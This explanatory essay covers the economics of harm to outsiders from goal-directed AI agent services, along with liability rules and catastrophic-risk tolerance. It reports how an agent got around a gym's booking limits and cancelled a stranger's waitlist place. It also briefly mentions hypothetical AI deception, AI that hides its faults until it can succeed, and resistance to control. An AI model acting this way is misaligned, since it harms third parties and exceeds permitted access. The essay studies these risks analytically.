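# Harm to third parties from goal-directed AI services, and how far markets and liability limit it

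## AI services, third parties and the economics of harm

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model, can use tools such as web search, email or a payment account, and takes a series of actions to complete a task set by a person. Companies sell agents, and the models inside them, as services. The customer names an outcome and the agent works out the steps. A customer who dislikes the result can complain, stop paying or go to a rival, but some of the damage can fall on people who never bought or used the service, and they have fewer options. Economists have studied such losses for about a century, mostly in connection with smoke, traffic and dangerous products. It is not settled how large the losses from AI services are, or whether markets and courts give AI companies enough reason to prevent them.

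### The gym waitlist

In 2026 an Australian man named Andrew had an AI assistant book his morning workouts. It ran on OpenClaw, an agent program by Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to websites, calendars, email and payment services. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The booking software did not check whether users were cancelling their own places, so the agent cancelled the place of the first person on the waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not.

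The evidence for the story is largely Andrew's own account and his exchange with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* uses the word "allegedly", and describes the stranger as losing a place in the class itself, while other accounts describe a place on the waitlist. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises the public on cyber security, issued a warning about the case (ASD, 2026), but the warning starts from a news report and adds no confirmation. The doubt matters little for working out which role each party played.

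Andrew was both the customer and the deployer, meaning the person or company that puts a system to work. The AI Incident Database entry *Andrew Bird* names two developers: Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 did the reasoning, and Steinberger. The displaced gym-goer was a third party, or outsider, meaning someone who is affected by a service but doesn't supply, buy or use it. The gym and its software supplier were also outsiders to the AI service, though the supplier could have prevented the episode with an ordinary permission check.

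The gym-goer bore a tiny loss, and nobody in Information Age's account pays compensation for it. Andrew tried to reverse the removal, which suggests that at least some customers care about strangers. Steinberger said that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. If he is right (and he has an interest in the matter), developers already do some work for people who don't pay them.

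### How much care is enough

A goal-directed AI service is an AI system, sold or used to do a task, that chooses its own steps towards a set outcome. A side effect is a result of pursuing a goal that is not itself part of the goal. Andrew wanted a better place in the queue, and the stranger's removal was the means to that but not part of what he wanted. ASD uses the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "go rogue" for actions that the original instructions do not explicitly outline. This usage is very broad, because customers pay for agents to fill in what the instructions leave out.

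An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on third parties and that the price does not reflect. Many side effects are not externalities. If an agent deletes its own customer's files, for example, the customer bears the harm and can switch to another provider. Deleting a stranger's booking does create an externality, because the harm falls on someone outside the transaction, and the customer may still be satisfied with the service.

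Care is any costly step that makes harm less likely or smaller, such as testing, limiting what an agent may do, or delaying a release. More care reduces harm, but each further step tends to cost more and prevent less. The standard economic approach is therefore to add the cost of care to the expected harm (the probability of harm times its size) and find the level of care with the lowest total. The figures below, in thousands of dollars a year, are invented for a booking service.

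| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm to outsiders | Total cost to society | Cost to a company that bears a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Testing before release | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Testing, plus human approval of each booking | 45 | 20 | 65 | 50 |

Testing alone gives society the lowest total cost. Human approval would cost another 25 and prevent only another 20 of harm. Socially optimal restraint is the level of care and activity at which more caution would cost society as much as the harm it prevents, and in this example it leaves 40 of harm. Withdrawing the service would eliminate that harm, but if the service is worth 150 to the company and its customers together, society would lose 150 to save 60. If it is worth 50, withdrawal is better, because even the tested service costs society more than it is worth.

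The last column shows why a company might choose differently. The share of harm borne is the fraction of the expected harm that the company able to prevent it ends up paying for, whether through damages, lost sales or otherwise. Testing costs 20 and prevents 60, so a company considering only its own finances will test if it bears at least a third of the harm, but will do nothing if it bears a quarter. The comparison requires somebody to know the probabilities, and it does not account for whether the people who suffer the remaining 40 agreed to it.

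Law is one way to raise the share. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its costs match the society column and it chooses to test. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If a court regards testing as reasonable care, a company that tests spends 20 and owes nothing, while a company that skips the tests owes 100. Either rule makes testing cheaper than skipping it, but the company pays the remaining 40 under strict liability, while the outsiders bear it under negligence. Product liability rules make makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. None of these rules works fully on a judgment-proof company, which is one that cannot pay the full damages it might owe.

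Agents complicate liability because several parties are involved. Axios points out that responsibility may fall on a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. If a court split the damages evenly among those four, each would pay a quarter. On the invented figures, none of them would then have reason to pay for the testing alone, even though the injured third party would be fully compensated. They could contract to share the cost of testing, if they could agree in advance on who does what.

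### Services, agents and measurable aims

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that AI would reach very high ability as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Earlier writing on advanced AI had tended to picture a single powerful machine with goals of its own. Translation is the model case of a bounded task, because the job ends once the text is translated. A translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still have no reason to do anything except translate. Drexler expected agents as well, but as one class of product among others. The book also argues that heavy optimisation would tend to make such systems safer, provided that the task is limited in space, time and scope, and that the measure of success penalises the system for the resources it uses and for unintended effects on people.

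Protection for outsiders depends almost entirely on that last penalty. Andrew's task, though seemingly limited to one man and one gym, included no penalty for making a stranger lose their place. A developer can add one, but doing so takes work and may make the product slightly less helpful to the paying customer, while the benefit goes to someone else.

Drexler thought AI services could help people build dangerous autonomous agents, strengthen criminals, or combine to produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. Some services would harm the people who enjoy them, as addictive games do. The risk closest to the gym case is that, in Drexler's words, "one person's service may be another person's threat", whether to business models, jobs, privacy or military security. Drexler also imagined a system with full access to the internet and one objective, to maximise the flow of money into certain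 accounts. It could bet on a fall in a company's shares and then cause the fall by manipulating news or crashing a power grid. If it crashed the grid, the account holder would profit and everyone who relied on the grid would be harmed.

Economists would not treat all of those threats alike. When a cheaper service takes a rival's customers, the buyers' savings offset the rival's loss, and the usual view is that the newcomer owes nothing. A loss of privacy has no such automatic offset. The waitlist is harder to classify because everyone behind the removed gym-goer moved up a place, so the gym-goer's loss is larger than the loss to society.

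Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised a related concern, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes alongside Drexler's argument. He argued that AI services will naturally do better at aims with an objective measure, such as clicks on a site or a corporation's profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users real value or acting responsibly. If so, better AI strengthens the pursuit of profit more than the checks on it, and side effects could grow even if nobody becomes more callous. Liability matters here partly because harm to strangers, unlike quarterly profit, often has no figure attached until somebody sues, and a company can optimise against the harm once it has a number.

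How fast this asymmetry closes depends partly on technical work. Drexler proposed training models on text and video to predict what people approve and disapprove of, then using those predictions to constrain other services. Christiano likewise thought safety research should make AI as good at the vague aims as at the bottom line. Neither proposal settles who would pay for the constraint.

### How much agency the market wants

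Even if bounded services are safer, buyers may not want them. Grace (2022) considers this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which examines the argument that superhuman AI would probably ruin humanity's future. One step in that argument is that economic value favours goal-directed systems. Grace partly accepts this, since a system that accepts an objective and works out the strategy saves its user that work. But goal-directedness comes in degrees, from a thermostat up to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, and buyers have reasons to prefer systems well short of that extreme. A system that pursues a badly stated goal without limit will hurt its own user. Grace also notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

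So the market should settle on systems that deliver much of what users want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Grace adds that this is probably "more agency than is socially optimal", because some of the side effects will harm other people, but that there seems no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. Users weigh only the side effects that affect them, so harm to others goes uncounted, as it does in the table above.

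The reassuring half of that aside is weaker than the worrying half because it holds only for tasks with known solutions. An agent confined to familiar means can drive a car from one address to another. But a system that reliably does something nobody has managed before must find methods nobody has checked, and some of those will interfere with other people's property or override their consent. Competition also makes tasks harder, as when a candidate in an election faces an opponent with an equally good AI. Users will avoid side effects they can see, but some harms build up unnoticed, and a method of control can work well until the AI reaches some level of ability and then fail.

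The persistence that causes trouble is also much of what customers are buying. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes both the gym episode and a major advance that Claude made on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after working through 650 failed ideas. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would have left the stranger's place alone, but it would also have been useless to the mathematicians. Some limits, such as a ban on cancelling other people's bookings, reduce an agent's capability by almost nothing. Companies have most reason to skip the limits that reduce it a good deal.

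### Whether competition supplies safety

People who trust competition to limit harm from AI services reason from ordinary markets. Buyers of cars and baby products value safety and pay extra for it, and manufacturers advertise it. When competition does reduce safety, it is usually because buyers thought the extra protection wasn't worth the price, as many once thought of seat belts. By the same reasoning, a company that sold agents that emptied its customers' bank accounts would soon go out of business.

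Even if all of this is true, it does not protect the gym-goer, because every example concerns a risk to the buyer. When an unsafe product harms strangers, a company that spends money to protect them has higher costs than its rivals and nothing extra to sell. The more careful defenders of competition accept this, but argue that externalities, not competition itself, cause the harm. On their view, there would be little to worry about if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers, and making companies pay for harm to outsiders would fix most of the problem.

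Competition will supply some safety without any help, because an agent that crashes performs badly. The safety that needs attention is the kind that does nothing to win customers or contracts. In a close race, companies can neglect it even when the danger falls entirely on them. Each may rationally accept more risk to itself to keep up, because falling behind would be worse for it. An auction in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins has the same structure. The bidders waste money, and waste more as the prize grows, even though nobody outside the auction loses anything. The pressure is strongest when rivals are level and a little extra effort changes who wins, and it is slight when one of them is far ahead.

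The two positions imply different remedies. If the only problem is losses to third parties, courts can largely solve it by making companies pay for those losses in full. If racing is a problem in its own right, companies may cut corners even when their own mistakes could ruin them, and adding liability for damages might change little. Deciding which position better describes AI companies requires evidence on three questions.

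The harm these services do to an outsider can be trivial, such as one lost place on a waitlist. But Axios expects that billions of agents could soon be acting for people, and the harm from even a rare fault adds up when a product is widely used. An assessment of the harm to outsiders should therefore consider the total and the worst case as well as the average.

Accepted risk is the highest probability of a given harm that a firm, a buyer or a society would tolerate in exchange for capability. This level can differ widely among the three for the same product, because the firm considers its profits, the buyer considers convenience, and only society as a whole has to consider harm to third parties.

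And how much restraint do companies actually show, compared with the amount that would be best for everyone, outsiders included?

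## Economic models of who should pay when AI harms outsiders

In the invented booking service, the company had three levels of care to choose from. Economists usually let care vary smoothly, which shows how restraint falls away as a company's share of the harm shrinks. Suppose a company spends x on care, an accident would do harm H to outsiders, and the probability of the accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. If the company bears a share λ (lambda) of the harm, it chooses the x that minimises

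x + λ·p(x)·H

The company's cost is its spending on care plus λ times the expected harm, where λ is the share of that harm it expects to pay for. Society's cost is the same sum with λ set to 1. The company spends on care until another dollar would reduce its expected payments for harm by only one dollar. At λ = 0.2, it therefore rejects any precaution that prevents less than five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

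For example, suppose H is $100 million and p(x) is 0.1/(1+x), with x in millions of dollars. With no care, the accident has a one in ten chance of happening and the expected harm is $10 million. The company's total cost, in millions, is x + 10λ/(1+x), which is lowest where (1+x)² = 10λ. If λ is 0.1 or less, the company spends nothing on care.

| Share of harm borne (λ) | Care ($m) | Chance of accident | Expected harm to outsiders ($m) | Care plus harm ($m) |
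|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 3.2% | 3.16 | 5.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 4.5% | 4.47 | 5.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 7.1% | 7.07 | 7.49 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 10% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

When a company bears half the harm it causes, the combined cost of harm and precautions is close to the lowest possible. Near that minimum, a little more care prevents only slightly more harm than it costs, so skipping it adds little to society's losses. Most of the avoidable loss arises when the company's share falls below half. The models in this section can't show how far below half the share is for AI services, because they assume a share or derive one from a legal rule. They can show whether a rule leads companies to take more or less care, but estimating how much requires other kinds of evidence.

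### What lowers and raises the share

Harm that nobody traces to the company lowers λ. If victims can prove one accident in five, the company's share is 0.2 even if it pays in full for each proven accident. The gym-goer who lost a place on the waitlist might have taken it for a software glitch. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding five times the harm in proven cases, but they would need to know how many cases go unproven. Developers also have some control over the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) shows that the best liability rule for medical AI depends on what can be learned from the record, and that developers can design the record along with the medical advice.

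Courts do not compensate some kinds of harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil points to AI systems that interfere in an election or spread misinformation, where no individual would have the right to sue. Weil, a law professor, favours broad liability for AI developers, so this is a concession. In other cases, the damages exceed the company's assets. These gaps multiply, so if victims trace half the harm, courts compensate half of that, and the company can pay half of what it then owes, the share of the harm it pays for (λ) is 0.125. The company in the example then spends about $0.12 million on care.

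However, the care that protects outsiders often protects customers too, and they pay for it. Suppose the accident would also cost customers $100 million, and that they understand the risk and pay less for a riskier service. The company then spends $2.16 million on care even if it owes outsiders nothing, and the expected harm to outsiders falls from $10 million to $3.16 million. The best level of spending rises to $3.47 million, because each dollar now protects two groups, but market pressure alone produces much of that spending.

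This overlap is probably the best reason for optimism about AI services, since an agent that misreads instructions or leaks data can harm customers and outsiders alike. But it protects outsiders only if customers notice the risk and respond to it. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, doubts that they do, partly because health and disability insurers don't raise a customer's premium for using a risky AI product. The interests of customers and outsiders can also conflict, as they did over the waitlist.

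### Careful use and too much use

The total harm from a service depends on how much it is used as well as how much care is taken with each use, and strict liability and negligence differ in their effect on the amount of use. Suppose the service in the example is worth $4 million to the company and its customers together. Even with the best level of care, it costs society $5.32 million, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the company faces that whole cost and withdraws the service. Under negligence, it spends $2.16 million on reasonable care, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and keeps offering the service. Outsiders bear the remaining $3.16 million.

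Courts could fix this by asking whether the activity was worth doing at all, but they rarely do. Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others on the road. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases, examining a developer's testing but not its decision to train and release a poorly understood system. This omission matters more for agents than for most products, because copying an agent costs little and its use can grow very fast.

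Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. In the gym case, unless courts reduced damages for careless victims, making the AI developer pay for everything would weaken the software supplier's reason to add a permission check, which was almost certainly the cheapest precaution. *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025) models how combinations of liability rules affect the output and autonomy of robots. In the model, the ranking of the rules changed with the size of the market, but extensive use of strict liability never ranked first.

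### Companies that cannot pay

Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, whether an accident does $100 million of harm or $100 billion. In the example, it behaves exactly like a company with λ = 0.2 and spends $0.41 million on care. It also runs the dangerous activity on too large a scale, because its costs leave out most of the harm.

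When a company has less to lose than the harm it could cause, negligence works better than strict liability, at least at getting the company to take care. If the court sets reasonable care at $2.16 million, a company that spends that much owes no damages, so the last few dollars of care remove its entire liability. On these figures, a company will meet the standard as long as it has more than $25 million to lose, a quarter of the possible harm. Under strict liability, a company with $25 million to lose would spend only $0.58 million on care. But negligence requires the court to know what reasonable care is. Weil argues that nobody knows this for advanced AI, because safety methods are still a research problem and a developer could follow every accepted practice and still be dangerous.

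In a 2005 article, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier examined when manufacturers should be liable for harm that users do to other people, including harm the users can't pay for. As De Chiara, Manna and Singh recount in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026), Hay and Spier found that making only users liable works perfectly if users can pay for the damage and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Users who will have to pay for accidents will pay more for a safe product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If users can't cover the damage, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall.

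Users of AI agents could be unable to pay most of the damages their agents cause. A user with $5 million who sets off a $100 million accident can pay a share of only 0.05, and on the figures above would spend nothing on care. Charging the developer the other $95 million restores the user's full incentive to take care, because the user then faces both possible damages and a higher price for the agent.

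A blunter version of the idea puts liability on whichever company in the chain has the most money. That company can pass the cost on by contract to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. The drawback is that this favours large developers, which can spread the cost of rare accidents over millions of customers, while small ones have to buy insurance or stay out of the market. Lawmakers would also have to stop large companies from moving risky products into subsidiaries with no assets.

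### Whether liability is worth its cost

The models discussed so far assume that lawsuits cost nothing. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that for many widely sold products the cost of lawsuits probably outweighs the benefit. They considered the benefit limited because makers already have reason to be safe, since buyers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards, and because injured people often have insurance. They estimated that getting a dollar to a victim uses up about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

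The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same year with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators and too little evidence that liability fails to deter. They also rejected the terms of the cost-benefit comparison, arguing that product liability lets people hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, which has value whether or not it makes products safer. That value is hard to quantify, and the argument is especially strong for outsiders, who never accepted the risk in exchange for a lower price.

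Does the 2010 argument cover strangers? Its point about regulators does, and so, for medical bills, does its point about insurance. The point about buyers does not, except through the overlap between customers' and strangers' safety. The worked example shows how much turns on that overlap. If the accident harms only outsiders, full liability cuts society's total from $10 million to $5.32 million. It costs $3.16 million in legal expenses at a dollar per dollar of damages, so it is worth having. Now suppose the accident would also do $100 million of harm to customers who already pay for safety. Full liability to outsiders then adds only $1.31 million of care and saves society about $0.54 million, while the lawsuits cost $2.24 million. (Both sums leave out the extra care a company might take to avoid legal bills.)

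Polinsky and Shavell's argument about strangers may well hold where an AI failure harms customers and strangers alike, as when an agent corrupts data that its owner shares with other firms. It is weakest where the agent does what the customer wanted and harms a stranger in the process.

### Developer or deployer

De Chiara and colleagues ask which company should pay when an AI system misleads a professional and a client suffers. In their model, an expert such as a physician chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky one benefits the physician, but in bad conditions it harms the patient by more than the physician gains. An AI system gives a recommendation that has some probability of resting on sound information and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. The physician can pay to check it, but checking catches only some baseless recommendations. The developer can spend money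 to make the system more reliable, but the physician can't see how much it has spent.

If the physician is liable, they check the system and choose treatments in the way that is best for society. But the developer spends nothing on reliability beyond the freely available technology, because it can't charge for improvements that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the physician may stop checking the system. A physician with little reputation at stake follows every favourable recommendation, while one with a lot at stake may avoid risky treatments that would have been worthwhile.

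Whether the physician or the developer should be liable depends on how reliable the AI system already is. When checking catches many serious mistakes, it can be better to hold the physician liable and give up the extra reliability that developer liability would bring. Once the system is reliable enough, checking is a waste of effort and the developer should be liable. With the illustrative numbers that De Chiara and colleagues plot, checking is worth the effort when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time, and developer liability becomes the better rule at roughly 65%. These thresholds don't apply to real products, but the shift toward developer liability as reliability improves suggests that a rule that suits today's AI may be wrong a few years later.

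They also find that better human checking can backfire when the developer is liable. If the physician catches 80% of baseless recommendations, the developer's expected damages from each one fall by 80%, so it may cut its investment by more than is efficient.

The patient is an outsider to the AI service but is still the physician's patient, and a physician who harms patients loses business. A stranger on a waitlist has no business to take away from the person running the agent. For strangers, the relevant version of the model is therefore the one where reputation matters little, and in that version developer liability leads to no checking at all. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a mixed rule under which the physician is liable unless they checked the system, in which case the developer pays. This rule gets physicians to check, sometimes too much, provided they can prove in court that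 they did.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a longer supply chain, in which one provider licenses a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines. The provider can train the model to be safer for all of them, and each agency can do further safety training for itself. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it collects only part of the gain in fees, which is half under a flat subscription with equal bargaining power.

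Tsoy finds that if a regulator merely moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and safety investment and profits stay the same. Adding new liability raises investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and investment can fall.

Tsoy seems to disagree with De Chiara and colleagues about whether it matters who pays, because their models make different assumptions about what buyers can see. In Tsoy's model, the agencies know how safe the AI model is when they negotiate the fee, so the fee adjusts to any division of liability. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the developer's effort is hidden, so the price can't reflect it. They confirm that this matters by letting buyers observe the system's accuracy, in which case making the user liable produces the best outcome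 on every count. Reliable public testing could therefore partly substitute for developer liability.

When buyers can't tell how safe a model is, contracts may make things worse. Tsalidis (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, says that frontier developers routinely disclaim liability and shift it to deployers who have limited ability to test the model. If that is accurate, the industry has chosen the arrangement that gives developers the least reason to invest in safety that buyers can't see. But Microsoft, for example, promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to more care.

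Tsoy's model covers outsiders only to the extent that fines or bad publicity have already turned their losses into a cost for the agencies. One of its welfare measures adds up profits and consumers' gains, and another subtracts harm to consumers, but neither counts anyone else's losses. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data.

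### Losses outside the firm

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) includes losses to outsiders in a model of AI and cyber attacks. A firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but firms with poor internal controls also give it more access to data and systems, so a break-in does more damage. If potential losses are high enough, a firm may respond to better AI by deploying less of it, purely to protect itself.

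Choi then supposes that each dollar the firm loses comes with a further loss to customers, partners and others, which the firm ignores. The table uses Choi's illustrative values, on a scale where a firm with no security worries would choose 4. The figures for a regulator who controls both deployment and security follow from Choi's formula.

| Sector | Share of loss the firm bears | Deployment the firm chooses | Best deployment if a regulator also controls security | Best deployment if the firm chooses its own security |
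|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 77% | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 67% | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 50% | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 40% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The financial firm shows that a firm can be visibly cautious and still not cautious enough. It deploys less than half as much AI as it would without security risk, but the best level, counting losses to outsiders, is much lower still. If AI became slightly more capable, the firm would deploy more, while a regulator who counted those losses would have it deploy less. Choi scaled the firms' own losses using industry data on the cost of breaches, but the outside losses are assumptions, and they include losses to the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The harm in the model also begins with an attacker, whereas an agent can hurt strangers in the course of its task without one.

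### Risks too large for damages

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products such as self-driving cars, which can harm third parties in ordinary accidents and also carry a small risk of harm too large for any company to pay for. The company chooses how much autonomy to give the product and how much to spend on safety research. Because it will never pay for the extreme harm in full, it tends to choose too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that courts can counter this by making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents, and that society can gain even if the extra charge reduces safety research.

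Autonomy raises the risk of both ordinary accidents and catastrophes, so a surcharge on the accidents that courts see also works as a tax on the catastrophes they can't charge for. But the surcharge doesn't encourage research aimed only at preventing catastrophes. If a developer finds a way to prevent a catastrophe but leaves ordinary accidents as frequent as before, its legal bills don't change, so it has no financial reason to pay for the work. Chen and Hua conclude that no liability rule achieves full efficiency in this case, and their later version in *The Economic Journal* adds that regulation limiting the risk of catastrophe can do better.

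Weil's proposal can be read as an attempt to close this gap. Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of uninsurable harm. In one example, an AI running a drug trial fails to recruit enough people honestly and manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the deception, and a more capable system might have hidden the same fault until it could do much greater damage. The damages would cover both the injuries and the risk of catastrophe that the developer had taken.

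The award depends on how much extreme risk the incident reveals, so a developer that removes that risk lowers its expected bill. Chen and Hua's flat surcharge doesn't provide this incentive. The approach works only if warning incidents are frequent. Suppose a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion in any one case. If 1,000 warning incidents occur for every catastrophe, courts can charge for a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion by spreading the damages over the 1,000 cases. With only ten warnings, the limit is $100 billion, and Weil accepts that punitive damages would then probably fail to motivate developers to reduce the most extreme risks. Government approval before release might be needed instead.

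The worrying case is an AI that behaves well until it can succeed, since it would produce few or no warnings. Courts would also find it hard to estimate the probability and cost of an event that has never happened, with billions of dollars at stake and each side hiring experts to dispute the other's figures. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a cruder rule that avoids the estimate. Damages would start from the actual harm plus a fixed sum, and that total would be multiplied by a set factor for each of eight danger signs that contributed, such as deception or resistance to the owner's control. With a factor of two, three signs would multiply the damages by eight. This rule is easier to apply, but someone still has to choose the factor, and a developer could try to avoid the listed signs without removing the danger.

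Weil lists further limits of liability. It doesn't reward developers for safety research that benefits the whole industry, so such research may need prizes or subsidies. It also has little effect on winner-take-all races, on governments, or on developers that move their assets abroad.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

All of these proposals make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Critics of broad liability reply that companies don't capture all of the benefit they create either. Suppose a service produces $100 million in benefits and $40 million in harm, and earns its maker $30 million. If the maker must pay for all the harm, it will close the service, and the world will lose $60 million in net benefit.

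Weil replies that prices can rise. If the service benefits customers more than it harms outsiders, customers should be willing to pay enough to cover the damages. How well this works depends on competition. Suppose a service costs nothing to run, each purchase does $8 of harm to outsiders, and the values potential customers place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $20. The table shows the average net gain to society per potential customer.

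| Market | No liability | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| One seller | $3.50 | $2.70 |

With competition and no liability, the service is free, and some people use it even though they gain less than the $8 of harm they cause. Full liability raises the price to $8 and those people stop, which is the best possible result. A single seller charges $10 even without liability and serves too few people. Full liability raises its price to $14 and turns away customers who would have gained more than $8. The critics' objection therefore has some merit where one company dominates, but the example assumes a fixed level of care. A company that can reduce the harm by being careful has a reason to do so only if it pays for that harm.

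Raising prices doesn't help a developer cover liability when the benefits go to people who aren't customers, or when the product is free. A researcher who publishes a free model can't charge users to cover damages and often can't control what they do with it. Full liability could end such projects even where the benefits are much larger than the harm. A court that counts the visible harm but ignores these diffuse, hard-to-measure benefits may leave society worse off than if it had done nothing.

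The usual economic answer is to pay for the benefits separately, through subsidies or prizes, and still charge companies for the harm. Excusing a company from damages rewards it in proportion to the harm it does, which has no particular connection to the benefits it provides. In practice, governments are often slower to grant subsidies than courts are to award damages, so there is still some case for reducing damages for useful products that do modest harm. There is almost no case for reducing them for catastrophes, where damages would exceed everything the company owns and it would pay too little even without a reduction.

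## Economic models of how much catastrophic risk is worth taking for capability

When a possible disaster is larger than anything a company could pay for, the main decision is whether to go ahead at all. In an invented example, a firm can release a more capable AI system that would earn it $50 billion but might cause a disaster that would wipe out the firm's entire value of $500 billion. Society would gain $2 trillion from the release and lose $100 trillion in the disaster. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome, goes ahead as long as the chance of disaster is below the gain divided by the loss.

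| Decision-maker | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that captures $50bn | $50bn | $500bn | 10% |
| Firm that captures $5bn | $5bn | $500bn | 1% |
| Society | $2tn | $100tn | 2% |

At a risk of 5%, the first firm has an expected gain of $25 billion, while society has an expected loss of $3 trillion. But a firm that captures only $5 billion of the gain, perhaps because rivals quickly copy the system, is too cautious from society's standpoint. At a risk of 1.5%, it holds back a release that has a positive expected value for society.

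Each firm bears 0.5% of the loss. The first captures 2.5% of the gain, so its limit on acceptable risk is five times society's. The second captures 0.25%, so its limit is half of society's. A firm takes too much risk when its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. Evidence that AI companies would escape most of the loss from a catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that they would take too much risk, because they would also miss out on most of the gain from a success. Nobody has measured either share for advanced AI.

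### How much extinction risk growth is worth

How much risk society should accept is harder to work out when the disaster is human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares economic growth with years of life. In its model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of use is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should never start.

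As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At an annual risk of 1%, society should stop taking the risk for more capability once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
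|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before (gamma = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the doubling before (gamma = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before (gamma = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When gamma is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption alone can improve life, which also limits what can be gained by gambling on enormous wealth. Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". When gamma is 1, the model recommends forty years of AI at a 1% risk and none at 2%, so it can't be used to decide whether to proceed.

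A second version of the model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble and solves for the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
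| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With gamma at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the extinction risk society would accept, but longer lives raise it much more. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and people also face a 1% annual chance of dying, so the future is worth about 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. A gamble with a 25% chance of extinction and a 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so society would accept a risk of about 25% for the longer lives alone.

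This result is sensitive to how much weight the future gets. If Jones lowers the discount rate until the future with longer lives becomes almost infinitely valuable, the accepted risk with infinite consumption rises above 90%. Without the longer lives, the same change lowers the accepted risk, to 3.1% when gamma is 2. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider it worse, and Jones notes that this view could justify lower limits on risk.

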